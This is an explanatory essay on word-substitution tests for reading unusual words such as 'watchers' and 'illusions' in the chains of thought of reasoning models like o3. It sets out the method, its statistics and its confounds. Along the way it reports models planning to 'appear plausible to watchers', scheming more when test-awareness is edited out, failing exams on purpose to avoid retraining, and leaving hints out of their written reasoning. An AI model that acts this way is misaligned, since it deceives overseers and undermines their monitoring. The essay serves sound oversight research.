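# Why word-substitution tests of meaning can mislead when applied to language models

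## How a word-substitution test works and how it can mislead

In a word-substitution test, a researcher replaces one word in a passage that a language model wrote, has the model continue from the edited passage, and compares the result with what the model does after the original. The researcher concludes that the word meant something to the model if the behaviour changes, and that the word did nothing if the behaviour stays the same.

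The test is attractive because some models now use words in their reasoning that people can't confidently interpret. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, read out an example that included the phrase "we can glean synergy customizing illusions". He then asked whether the model had schemed, meaning covertly pursued a goal its developers didn't intend. It is hard to tell from the text alone. Replacing a word and seeing what changes sometimes helps, but the test can also make a meaningful word look meaningless, or the reverse.

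### Tokens, chains of thought and coined words

Language models read text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The divisions don't always fall where a person would expect. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* (2026), an essay on the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, gives an example. While solving logic puzzles about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each full name is one token and each abbreviation is two, so the shorthand increased the number of tokens.

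A chain of thought is ordinary text that a reasoning model writes in a separate channel before its answer (*what is reasoning*, 2026). In *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, Linch (2026) explains that the model runs once, writes some intermediate thoughts in natural language, takes them back in as input, and repeats until it has an answer or hits a limit on thinking time. Word-substitution tests depend on this loop, because a researcher who edits the text can change what the model writes next.

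A coined word is one that a model has invented, or an ordinary word that it uses in a sense of its own. The second kind is the main concern here. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reproduces a chain of thought from OpenAI's model o3 that contains a plan to "appear plausible to watchers". "Watchers" is an ordinary English word, but o3 seems to use it for people who might be inspecting its work.

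Asking a model what it means by a word yields poor evidence. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) summarises an interview with Bronson Schoen, an Apollo researcher who reads chains of thought for a living. According to that summary, a model that keeps writing "illusions" in its reasoning will deny having used the word when a user asks about it.

Models also leave things out of their written reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic put hints in test questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%, according to 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), an article on a Japanese science site. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, since Claude's chains were about 1.4 times as long when they left the hint out. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents easier to audit,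 offers a general reason for distrust: a model can produce a plausible chain because its words and steps go together in the training text, whether or not they led to the answer. Both models are now old and newer ones may do better, but a model's explanation of a word still needs checking.

### Do o3's strange words mean anything?

The best-documented coined words come from o3. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of scheming, with an appendix on unusual terminology in o3's reasoning. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* reports that "watchers" had a fairly stable sense and often stood for human overseers, while "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with rule-breaking. It also reports that "illusions" and "overshadow" changed meaning from place to place, often inside cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

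o3 uses these odd words often. In the discussion under *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, one reader cites the study's finding that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. A ratio that large depends heavily on how rare the word normally is. If a word normally appears once in ten million words, 60,000 times as often is six in a thousand. The same reader also gives a direct rate for "Redwood", which reached 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens of reasoning in some tests, or about one every 2,900 tokens. The odd words were more frequent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, than in the scheming tests, so o3 did not use them only in situations where it had something to hide.

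High frequency doesn't show that a word means anything, because filler is frequent too. One view is that the words are by-products of training. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model attempts many problems, and training makes everything it did in a successful attempt a little more likely. If the model happens to repeat a word by mistake just after some good reasoning, training can reinforce the repetition along with the reasoning. 1a3orn calls such words spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products with no function of their own, and predicts that removing them should hurt performance a little or not at all. The rival view is that the model has developed a vocabulary that helps it solve problems, in which case removing the words should hurt performance a great deal.

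One of the six possible explanations 1a3orn lists makes this experiment harder to interpret. A run of near-nonsense might help a model that is stuck, much as a walk helps a person. Deleting the run would then hurt performance even though no word in it means anything. Jozdien, who was writing a paper on illegible reasoning at the time, commented that they expected performance to drop somewhat without the strange words, but that such a drop is hard to tell apart from the effect of giving the model text it would not normally produce.

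OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) strengthens the case for meaning, at least for some words. Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed an o3 training run that came before any safety training. At successive stages, they measured how often the terms "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the story of the task, such as whoever might be grading or monitoring the model. The model rarely used the terms early on, but it used them more as training went on, and a growing share of the uses referred to oversight. Noticing this took extensive manual review, because "scoreboard" doesn't stand out the way "disclaim overshadow" does.

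"Redwood" is a looser case. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and across five scheming tests the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the uses varied but generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment, so the word has a meaning of sorts, but one too loose for a dictionary definition.

The same researcher, Schoen, is more guarded about the vocabulary as a whole. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen describes words that become much more common during training and change with context without settling on stable meanings. Techno 之王 reports Schoen's rough estimate that the words are close to their English sense about a third of the time and too vague to pin down the rest of the time, though this is only one experienced reader's impression.

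Sceptics have decent evidence too. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* tested the idea that models invent denser languages to save space. A passage of DeepSeek's clipped shorthand took 92 tokens, while the same passage written out in full took 89. The essay concludes that the model was imitating people's hurried notes. A commenter on the essay adds that models from many other companies, some of them more capable than o3, reason in something much closer to normal English. This would be surprising if the strange words were needed for good reasoning.

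A member of the team that studied o3 replied there that the long loops, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", seem to come mostly from the safety training that OpenAI applied at the end. Before that stage, the loops were much rarer, but familiar words were already taking on new senses, so the two effects, which people had been treating as one, seem to be separate.

The two sides in this exchange seem closer than they sound. Both think the long loops probably serve no purpose. The essay's defender also allows that a word like "watchers" could take on a special meaning, and objects mainly to calling this a new language. That leaves many phrases in between, like "disclaim illusions", which may mean something in one sentence and nothing in the next. Almost all the evidence about them comes from people reading transcripts and arguing over what the model meant, so an experiment would help.

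### Who can run the test

Very few people can run a word-substitution test on o3. A researcher needs to read the raw chain of thought, edit it and have the model continue from the edited version, but OpenAI keeps o3's chains private. Apollo could work on them because it was a partner. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) mentions rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, for the length of the project.

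The partners did use that access to run a test similar to word substitution. The model schemed more when they removed statements from its reasoning recognising that it was probably in a test, and less when they inserted such statements. The logic is the same as in a word-substitution test, but the edits covered whole thoughts, which are easier to interpret than a single word of uncertain meaning.

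Outsiders have less to work with, because companies show them summaries in place of the raw reasoning. These are a bad substitute, since the test depends on the exact wording. Techno 之王 describes a paper that compared the two and found that the summaries systematically made the original sound nicer, turning a complaint about a tedious task into excitement at a challenge. An outsider can also type the odd words into a prompt, as one user did when asking o3 for a sudoku puzzle, but this shows how the model handles a user's words, and it may handle its own differently.

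Outsiders can't edit o3, but they can edit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI has released a family of these called gpt-oss, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) offers their raw reasoning for analysis and safety research. However, the September 2025 study reports that o3's vocabulary was not observed in gpt-oss-120b. Outsiders therefore have to work with other words in other models, and their results bear on o3 only by analogy.

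The problem may get worse, because a word-substitution test can't examine reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequential reasoning.

### Running the test

Suppose a researcher does have the access and wants to know whether "watchers" means overseers to some model. The model is taking an exam it has a reason to fail, and the behaviour of interest is whether it gives wrong answers on purpose. The test then goes like this:

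1. Collect passages in which the model used "watchers", and decide in advance which outcome to record.
2. Pick the replacement words. "Overseers" is a synonym if the guess about the meaning is right, and "visitors" is a contrasting word.
3. Edit each passage, changing the tested word and leaving the rest alone.
4. Let the model continue from the edited passage many times, and from the original passage just as many times.
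5. Score each continuation for the outcome, here deliberate failure.
6. Compare the two rates.

The repetition in step 4 matters because a model picks its words partly at random and can do different things after identical text. The Cognitive Revolution mentions two studies of reasoning, *Thought Branches* and *Thought Anchors*, which found that even a whole sentence in a chain of thought shifts the odds of an outcome and seldom decides it alone. One continuation from each version would therefore show very little. The effect of a swap is a difference between two probabilities:

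Δ = p(edited) − p(original)

Here p(original) and p(edited) are the probabilities of the outcome when the model continues from the original and edited texts. In an invented example, the model fails on purpose in 60 of 100 continuations with "watchers" and in 45 of 100 with "visitors", so Δ is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, a drop of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 0.07. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly −0.29 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero. With 400 continuations of each version and the same rates, the interval shrinks to about −0.22 to −0.08. A small test can easily miss a real effect, even if it has no subtler problems.

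Averaging over passages can also hide an effect. If a word moves the outcome by 30 points in a third of its uses and has no effect in the rest, its average effect is 10 points. A researcher who reports only that average makes the word look weak everywhere. This is a real possibility with o3, whose vocabulary shifts, and it is a reason to report effects passage by passage. The stage of training matters too, since "watchers" did not function the same way early in o3's training as it did late.

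Step 4 also involves a choice. The researcher can discard everything after the edited word and let the model continue from there, or keep the original later text and record only how the final answer changes. Letting the model continue measures the word's total effect, including its effect through any later reasoning that depends on it. Keeping the later text measures only the word's direct effect on the answer, because the rest of the reasoning stays fixed.

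The frozen version takes less compute and is less noisy, but it is badly suited to finding out whether a word mattered. Suppose the original chain contains, a few lines after "watchers", a decision to get exactly five questions right. With that line still in place, the model will probably get five right whatever word replaces "watchers". The swap would then show no effect even if "watchers" was the whole reason for the decision. Free continuation avoids this problem, but it adds randomness, and the model may repair the edit as it writes. For a fair baseline, the researcher also has to regenerate from the original passage, because the model's first continuation is just one draw from many.

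### What the result is supposed to show

If a model's behaviour depends on a word's meaning, replacing the word with a synonym should leave the behaviour unchanged, and replacing it with a contrasting word should change it. So if replacing "watchers" with "overseers" makes no difference, but replacing it with "visitors" makes the model fail deliberately less often, the natural reading is that the model took "watchers" to mean overseers.

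The test needs both replacements. If the researcher tries only "visitors" and behaviour changes, the cause could be any disturbance to the text. If the researcher tries only "overseers" and behaviour stays the same, the original word may have meant overseers or may have meant nothing. If both replacements change behaviour, either the guess about the meaning was wrong or the editing itself caused the change.

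Synonym swaps are circular for coined words, because choosing a synonym requires guessing the meaning that the test is meant to find. The guess is reasonable for "watchers" but hard to make for "illusions", since a word that fits one passage may be wrong for the next. A swap may fail only because the researcher guessed badly.

Even with good replacements the result can go wrong in two ways. The table takes the swap to a contrasting word.

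| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The word has meaning for the model** | Correct detection | False null: a meaningful word looks inert |
| **The word is inert** | False positive: an inert word looks meaningful | Correct null |

Which mistake is worse depends on what the test is used for. When someone is monitoring a model for deception, a false null is worse because it would seem to justify ignoring a word like "watchers" just where the model is reasoning about how to avoid getting caught. False positives are the bigger concern for someone arguing that models have a private language, since filler words could seem to have hidden meanings if every clumsy edit changed the outcome.

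Anything other than the tested word's meaning that changes the result, or hides a change in it, is a confound. Five of them do most of the damage:

1. The surrounding text may already carry the word's meaning, so the model loses nothing when the word goes.
2. The replacement brings associations of its own, and these can move behaviour even if the original word did nothing.
3. The old and new words may split into different tokens or different numbers of tokens, so the swap changes more of the model's input than one word.
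4. The edited sentence may be ungrammatical or very unlikely, and the model may react to the oddity.
5. The model may notice the swap, ignore it or repair it as it continues.

Several of these can act in the same test and cancel each other out. An odd replacement might raise deliberate failure by ten points while the loss of the word's meaning lowers it by ten, leaving a Δ of zero even though the word mattered. Running more continuations won't fix this, because it only makes the estimate more precise.

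## Choosing the passage: context that already carries the meaning

The passage a researcher chooses for a word-substitution test can determine the result. Suppose a model taking an exam writes, "The people grading this may read my working, so I should look plausible to watchers." In another version, it writes only, "I should look plausible to watchers." The word "watchers" may mean the same thing in both. But if the researcher changes it to "visitors" in the longer passage, the model will probably continue as before, because the sentence still mentions the people grading the exam.

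A word-substitution test measures what a word adds to its context. If the context is redundant, meaning that the model can recover the word's contribution from it, the word can add very little even if it carries a lot of meaning, and the test then gives a false null.

### How much a word adds

Information theory has a quantity that captures the problem, conditional mutual information:

I(W;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,W)

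Here W is the word, C is the rest of the text, and Y is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as whether the model acts as if someone is monitoring it. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is zero when the outcome is certain and one when two outcomes are equally likely. The formula subtracts the uncertainty about Y given both the context and the word from the uncertainty given the context alone. If the context already settles Y, the word has no uncertainty left to remove, so the result is zero whatever the word means. A swap doesn't compute this quantity, which is an average over many words and contexts, but it also fails to reveal a word's meaning when the context already settles Y.

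Suppose the word "watchers" favours the reading "someone is monitoring me" over "nobody is" by 20 to 1, and that the word and the context are independent evidence, so their odds multiply. In a neutral context, the odds with the word are 20 to 1, a probability of about 0.95, and deleting the word lowers that probability to 0.5. In a context that already favours monitoring by 19 to 1, the odds with the word are 380 to 1.

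| Context | Probability with the word | Probability without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Favours monitoring 19 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The word is equally strong evidence in both rows, but deleting it in the loaded context has just over a tenth of the effect it has in the neutral one. The information measure is also lower in the loaded context. If the model could have written either this word or one that points just as strongly the other way, the choice carries about 0.72 bits in the neutral context and 0.17 bits in the loaded one.

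A small effect is also hard to detect. If a model acts on the monitoring reading with these probabilities and a researcher runs 100 continuations of each version, the neutral passage gives a difference of 45 points with a standard error of about 5, while the loaded passage gives a difference of only 5 points with a standard error of about 2. The test will miss the smaller difference roughly half the time. The problem is worse if the model acts only above a threshold. In the loaded passage, a model that fails the exam on purpose whenever it is more than 90% sure of being monitored will do so with or without the word, so no number of continuations will reveal a difference.

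Reporting log-odds helps a little, because deleting the word lowers the log-odds by the same amount, about 3, in both contexts. But estimates of log-odds are unstable near certainty. If the true probability is 0.997, about three in four samples of 100 continuations will show the behaviour every time, and the estimated log-odds will then be infinite.

Substituting a contrasting word should work better than deleting the word, because the new word adds evidence against the original reading. If "visitors" favoured the no-monitoring reading by 20 to 1, the probability in the loaded context would fall to about 0.49, which the test would easily detect. But this works only if the model takes "visitors" at face value, which it may not.

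Linguists call it coercion when a word clashes with its grammatical setting and readers adjust its meaning to fit, as when they take "I drank the bottle" to mean the bottle's contents. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested models of various sizes on such sentences and reports that the larger ones interpret them correctly, even with made-up words. It seems reasonable to extrapolate that a model that has just written about people grading its exam can read "visitors" in "look plausible to visitors" as the graders. Replacing "watchers" with "visitors" then changes nothing, and the researcher wrongly concludes that "watchers" was filler.

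### What models recover from nonsense

Experiments that remove far more than one word suggest that models can often fill in missing meaning. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced the content words of various texts with invented strings, but kept the word order, the grammatical endings and small words like "the" and "to". "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", and the neighbouring sentences were just as garbled. A model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair".

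Another of their examples shows that one word can change a model's whole reading of a text when the context doesn't supply that word's meaning. A Reddit user had asked whether ontbijtspek, a Dutch breakfast bacon, is safe to eat raw. Given the nonsense version, OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether MSG is safe to eat in the United States. The researchers then restored the word "Netherlands", since nothing else in the text identified the country, and o3 produced a question about whether a Dutch smoked beef counts as raw meat.

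These demonstrations are hand-picked. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, measured the ability on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, mostly using GPT-5.1. They scored each translation by its similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. When they replaced every content word with the same string, "BLANK", so that the model couldn't tell which words recurred, the average was again 0.59.

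The gap between 0.59 and 0.43 is real but smaller than the chair example suggests. Models tend to recover the gist of a passage but lose the details. In a passage about US law, they worked out that federal law overrides state law, but guessed that a rule about hearing aid labels concerned cigarettes. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas never saw any model guess hearing aids. So context can probably replace a word that contributes something general, such as the presence of an overseer, but a swap is more likely to show an effect when the word contributes something specific, such as which overseer it is.

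Nouns were among the hardest words to recover, while "think", "know" and "want" were among the easiest, and rare words were harder than common ones. The coined terms "watchers" and "illusions" are nouns used in unusual senses, so they may be less redundant than the average word. But Lupyan and Yang found that only reasoning models did the task well, and that base models, which are trained only to predict text, couldn't do it at all. If that pattern holds, the same passage can be redundant for a strong model but not for a weak one, and false nulls should become more common as models improve.

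In these experiments, the model was told that some words were nonsense and asked for a translation. A model continuing its own reasoning gets no such instruction. The experiments therefore show what a model can recover when asked to, which is an upper limit on what it will recover in a swap test.

The hints are more likely to have come from the context than from the invented words themselves. Lupyan and Yang chose strings with few similar English words so that the strings wouldn't suggest meanings. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that language models are much less sensitive than people to the parts of invented words.

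A researcher can't reliably tell by reading a passage whether its context gives the model a word's meaning. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open models on 8,880 short questions about made-up things. A typical item is "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", from which a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. Models generally did better than chance on sentences with causal words like "because". They performed at chance on sentences with "although" or "even though", which support the same kind of inference, and training in reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem. A passage that seems to a researcher to give away the word's meaning may therefore still be suitable for the test, while one that seems to reveal little may not be.

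### Chains of thought with parts missing

Experiments on models' own reasoning come closer to the real test. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected chains of thought from gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OLMo-3.1-32B on competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. They damaged the chains in various ways and returned each one to the model that wrote it. The model then had to answer immediately, so that it couldn't solve the problem again in writing.

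On the maths problems, gpt-oss-120b got 91.3% right with its chain intact. When the researchers masked every letter of the alphabet, leaving only digits and symbols, it got 96.0%. When they deleted the letters instead, it got 90.0%. Masking the correct answer wherever it appeared lowered accuracy more, but the model still got 73.3%, so in most cases it could recover the answer from the surrounding arithmetic. Swapping a single English word in these chains would almost certainly have shown no effect.

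The words still matter a great deal together, even where the models can do without any one of them. Shuffling all the words in a maths chain left the three models with between 62% and 90% accuracy, but replacing each word with a random word from the chain left them with 3% or less.

Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the lines of a chain lowered gpt-oss-120b's maths accuracy by less than half a point. Their summary presents this as a general result, but on programming problems OLMo fell from 55.9% to 46.3% when they shuffled the lines, and to almost zero when they shuffled the words. They also report that masking digits reduces maths accuracy to zero, but the answers are numbers, so masking hides the answer as well as the working. A chain's redundancy depends on the task, and there is no reason to expect the maths figures to apply to a model reasoning about whether to fail an exam.

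Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, ran a similar experiment on multiple-choice questions with newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In one set-up, accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 49.9% without reasoning text and 84.2% with it. Accuracy fell only to 83.5% when the sentences were shuffled and to 69.6% when the words were shuffled, which is still far better than with no text.

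They then tried a version of the contrasting swap, replacing words in the reasoning that came from the correct option with words from a wrong one. Accuracy dropped, but the model chose the planted wrong option only about 6–8% of the time. The rest of the reasoning mostly kept the model on its answer, or at least away from the planted one. Chen and colleagues saw the same resistance, with accuracy staying at 91.3% when they inserted a sentence giving a false answer three times as often as the true answer appeared. So a contrasting word often has much less effect than its dictionary meaning would suggest, as the "visitors" example assumed.

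The chain as a whole is not redundant. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced entire chains with filler, which lowered open reasoning models' accuracy on maths benchmarks by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences lowered it by at most 4.5 points. They also prove that, on problems that need many steps in sequence, replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on it reduces accuracy to what the model could have managed without reasoning. This is because a language model does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token, so it can only do longer calculations by writing down intermediate results. In small models trained on such problems, accuracy fell from 100% to about 1 in 60, the rate expected from guessing.

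The redundancy is therefore mostly between parts of the chain of reasoning, because the question alone can't replace the chain, at least on hard problems. It makes sense to start with passages from tasks that the model fails without its reasoning, because on easy tasks deleting the whole chain might not change the answer. Such a failure shows only that the chain matters, and the rest of the chain may still make any one word redundant.

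It may also matter which model wrote the text. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes training a small model on chains of thought with random steps deleted. With chains from DeepSeek's R1, deleting 20% of the steps raised the small model's score on a hard maths test by a relative 5%. With chains from gpt-oss-120b, the same kind of deletion did much more damage. This suggests that some models pad their reasoning much more than others, though steps that are redundant for training may not be redundant for a model in the middle of a problem.

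### Two mentions that are each enough

Backup is a bigger problem when several parts of a text are each sufficient for the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a model mentions watchers twice, and either mention alone would make it fail the exam on purpose. If the researcher replaces only one mention, the other still produces the failure. Testing the mentions one at a time therefore gives each a score of zero, even though together they are the whole cause.

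Aaron Mueller's 2024 paper *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* makes the general argument. Researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks often change one thing and count it as a cause only if the output changes. Mueller points out that this method misses causes whenever several are each sufficient on their own. He also warns that effects found this way don't always carry through a series of steps. A word can affect the next sentence, and that sentence can affect the answer, even though changing the word doesn't change the answer.

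Chen and colleagues applied three edits to gpt-oss-120b's maths problems, alone and in combination: deleting the question, masking the letters in the chain, and shuffling the chain's lines.

| Edits | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| Question deleted | 89.3 |
| Letters masked | 96.0 |
| Lines shuffled | 90.9 |
| Question deleted, letters masked | 92.8 |
| Question deleted, lines shuffled | 91.3 |
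| Letters masked, lines shuffled | 90.6 |
| All three | 54.0 |

No single edit lowers the score by more than two points, and no pair lowers it by even one, but all three together lower it by 37. A careful researcher who tested every edit alone and in pairs would have concluded that the question, the prose and the order of the lines were all unnecessary.

How much the prose matters also depends on what else the model has to go on. With everything else in place, masking the letters raised accuracy by 4.7 points. With the question deleted and the answer masked, also masking the letters cut accuracy from 63.7% to 18.8%.

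Shapley values, an idea from game theory, are one way to divide credit in such cases. The method considers every order in which the parts could be added to the text, records how much each part changes the outcome when it is added, and averages over the orders. Whichever mention of watchers is added first raises the outcome from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each mention comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of one half, which is more sensible than zero.

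Leo Gao proposed this approach for reasoning models in 2023, in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*. He noted that models sometimes seem to ignore parts of their written reasoning, and that larger models do so more often. Redundancy might explain some of this, since a larger model may be better at filling in what is missing.

A commenter objected that Shapley values assume the parts can come in any order, but order matters in language. This problem seems avoidable to me, because the orders are used only for averaging.

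The researcher leaves the words in place and varies only which ones to mask. But text with several masked words is strange, and this may affect the model's output.

A bigger limitation is that a value of one half can describe very different situations:

| How the mentions work | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
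| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each contributes half | ½ | 1 | ½ |

Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell these cases apart. With two mentions there are only four versions of the text to run, so it is better to report all four results.

Each added part doubles the number of versions, so 30 parts need over a billion, and researchers have to approximate. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to the mathematical expressions in the worked examples in prompts. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) estimates how much each unit of a chain influences later units, using a number of model runs that grows only in proportion to the number of units. These runs can't cover every combination, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how the units combine. For a single coined word with two or three mentions,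 the exact calculation takes few enough runs to be practical.

### Fixed phrases

Sometimes the words right next to the one being replaced already carry its meaning. In one evaluation of o3, the word "marinade" appeared 114 times, and 100 of those were in the same phrase. If the model treats the phrase as one unit, the other words may be enough to identify it, in which case replacing "marinade" alone will have no effect.

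The figure of 100 in 114 doesn't prove this, because it only shows how often "marinade" occurs with the rest of the phrase. Redundancy depends on how often the rest of the phrase occurs with "marinade". If the model always completes the phrase with that word, the word adds nothing to its neighbours, but if the model completes it in ten different ways, the choice of "marinade" could matter a lot. A researcher should count both frequencies.

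Fixed phrases can also produce a false positive. "Kick the bucket" means to die, but "kick the pail" doesn't, even though a pail is a bucket. Someone who swapped in "pail" and saw a change might conclude that "bucket" has a special meaning, when the meaning belongs to the whole phrase.

Wang and Wei's experiments give some reason to think that short phrases matter to models. When they shuffled the reasoning in blocks of three words instead of single words, keeping the order within each block, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 78.3%. This closed more than half of the gap between shuffling single words and shuffling sentences. On two of their three multiple-choice benchmarks, 64–70% of the words that overlapped with the question or the correct option were in stretches of three words or fewer. Maths problems often needed blocks of five words.

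So the phrase may be the right unit to swap. For "disclaim illusions", a researcher could replace "disclaim", "illusions" and the whole phrase separately. If behaviour changes only when both words are replaced, either word was enough to convey the meaning. If replacing either word alone changes behaviour as much as replacing both, the phrase probably works as a unit, or the altered phrase is odd enough to affect the model's behaviour.

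The 14 uses of "marinade" outside the phrase need a separate analysis, because an average over all 114 uses would hide an effect that appears only in those 14.

### Controls for redundant context

The simplest control is to mask the word and see how well the model can guess its meaning. The researcher replaces "watchers" with a blank, asks the model to fill it in about 50 times, and counts the guesses that have the suspected meaning. "Graders" should count as a success, since the model has recovered the meaning.

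Lupyan and Yang did something close to this. After each translation, they asked the model for a one-word equivalent of every nonsense word and scored each answer by its similarity to the original word in a standard numerical representation of word meanings. That scoring would work badly for coined words, because the standard representation of "watchers" reflects its ordinary sense. People or another model would have to judge the guesses instead. Lupyan and Yang's comparison with random passages is still worth copying. If the model guesses "graders" just as often when the blank is in an unrelated passage, the guess is not evidence that this context conveys the meaning.

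The model under test should do the guessing, using exactly the text it will have during the test. That includes the text after the edited word only if the researcher keeps it. Later text often improves the guess. In one of Lupyan and Yang's examples, the similarity score for a translated sentence rose from 0.37 to 0.64 once the model had the text that followed it. This is another reason to prefer free continuation, since keeping the later text gives the model more context from which to recover the meaning.

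The researcher can then sort the passages by how guessable the word is and look at the effect of the swap in each group:

| | The swap changes behaviour | The swap changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Word hard to guess** | The word probably matters | The word is probably inert |
| **Word easy to guess** | The replacement brought in something new, or the edit disturbed the model | Uninformative |

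If a word has meaning, replacing it should have a larger effect when the word is harder to guess from context. A null result is therefore much stronger evidence against meaning in passages where the word is hard to guess. These passages might differ from the others in other ways, such as how difficult the problem is, so it helps to compare passages from the same task.

Replacing every mention of a word at once removes the simplest redundancy. The researcher should also look for pronouns and synonyms, because "they might check" can still imply watchers after the word is gone. If the same replacement is used throughout, and "visitors" grade the exam, read the working and punish cheats, the model can learn that "visitors" means overseers, much as it can follow a planning puzzle with renamed actions. Lupyan and Yang found that nonsense words were easier to translate when they appeared several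 times. Using a different neutral word for each mention avoids this problem, but their "BLANK" result suggests that the rest of the text will still convey the meaning.

The most informative control is to edit the context cues as well as the word. With one cue, this takes four versions: both intact, only the word changed, only the cue changed, and both changed. In the earlier example with odds of 20 to 1 and 19 to 1, the probabilities are 0.997, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. Changing either one alone lowers the probability by about 5 points, and changing both lowers it by about 50, which a test using only the first two versions would miss.

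Two cues give eight versions of a passage, or 3,200 continuations at 400 each. The example from Chen and colleagues, where the loss appeared only when all three edits were made together, suggests that removing one cue will sometimes not be enough. The researcher can use the mask-and-guess score, which takes little computation, to decide when to stop, removing cues until the model can no longer guess the word and only then running the swap.

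Some cues, however, can't be deleted without spoiling the test. If the model would deliberately fail the exam because the instructions mention that high scorers will be retrained, deleting that line also removes its reason to fail. The model will then answer honestly whichever word the researcher uses, so the test will still show no effect. A better edit would keep the threat of retraining and remove only the remark about people reading the working.

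## Choosing the replacement: the associations a new word brings

Once a researcher has a passage whose context doesn't give the word away, they have to decide what to put in its place. Replacing "watchers" with "visitors" takes one word out and puts another in, and the test measures only the combined effect:

p(visitors) − p(watchers) = [p(visitors) − p(neither)] − [p(watchers) − p(neither)]

Each p is the probability that the model fails the exam on purpose, and p(neither) is what that probability would be if no word in that position influenced it. The first bracket is the effect of adding "visitors", and the second is the effect "watchers" had.

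Suppose the model fails on purpose 60% of the time with "watchers", 45% of the time with "visitors", and 50% of the time with neither word. Replacing "watchers" with "visitors" lowers the rate by 15 points, but only 10 of them come from removing "watchers". The other 5 come from adding "visitors", and the rate would drop by those 5 points even if "watchers" had no effect. Another replacement, such as "enemies", could raise the rate by as much as removing "watchers" lowers it, and the test would then show no change.

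We can't measure p(neither) directly, because every way of removing the word has an effect too. Deleting it breaks the sentence, and replacing it with a blank or a nonsense word makes the sentence odd in a different way.

### What else differs between two words

Two words can have the same denotation, meaning that they refer to the same thing, and still differ in connotation, which is the attitude a word suggests. They can also differ in topic association, the subjects that usually surround a word, and in familiarity, which is how often the model has met it. If "watchers" means the people monitoring an exam, some possible replacements compare like this:

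| Replacement | Denotation | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| overseers | Same | Suggests authority and forced labour |
| invigilators | Same | Belongs to exams, and is rare in American English |
| guardians | Close | Warmer, and suggests protection |
| spies | Close | Hostile, and suggests secrecy |
| visitors | Different | Friendlier, and suggests tourism or websites |

A model might fail on purpose more often when "watchers" is replaced with "spies" than with "guardians", just because spies seem hostile. A researcher who treated either word as a plain synonym could see the behaviour change and wrongly conclude that "watchers" doesn't refer to people watching.

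Familiarity is especially hard to match for coined words. o3 writes "overshadow" far more often than people do, so almost any replacement will be less familiar in o3's reasoning, even if it is more common in English. Researchers rarely know how often a word appeared in a model's training in the relevant sense, unless they trained the word into the model themselves.

A word's topic associations can strongly affect a model's output even when the word is irrelevant. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) called this "semantic leakage", after a model was told that a man likes yellow and said he was a school bus driver. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether such answers could be guesses about the person's character by giving the preference to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The answers of all nine models still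 leaned towards koalas more often than chance, and in four models the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person.

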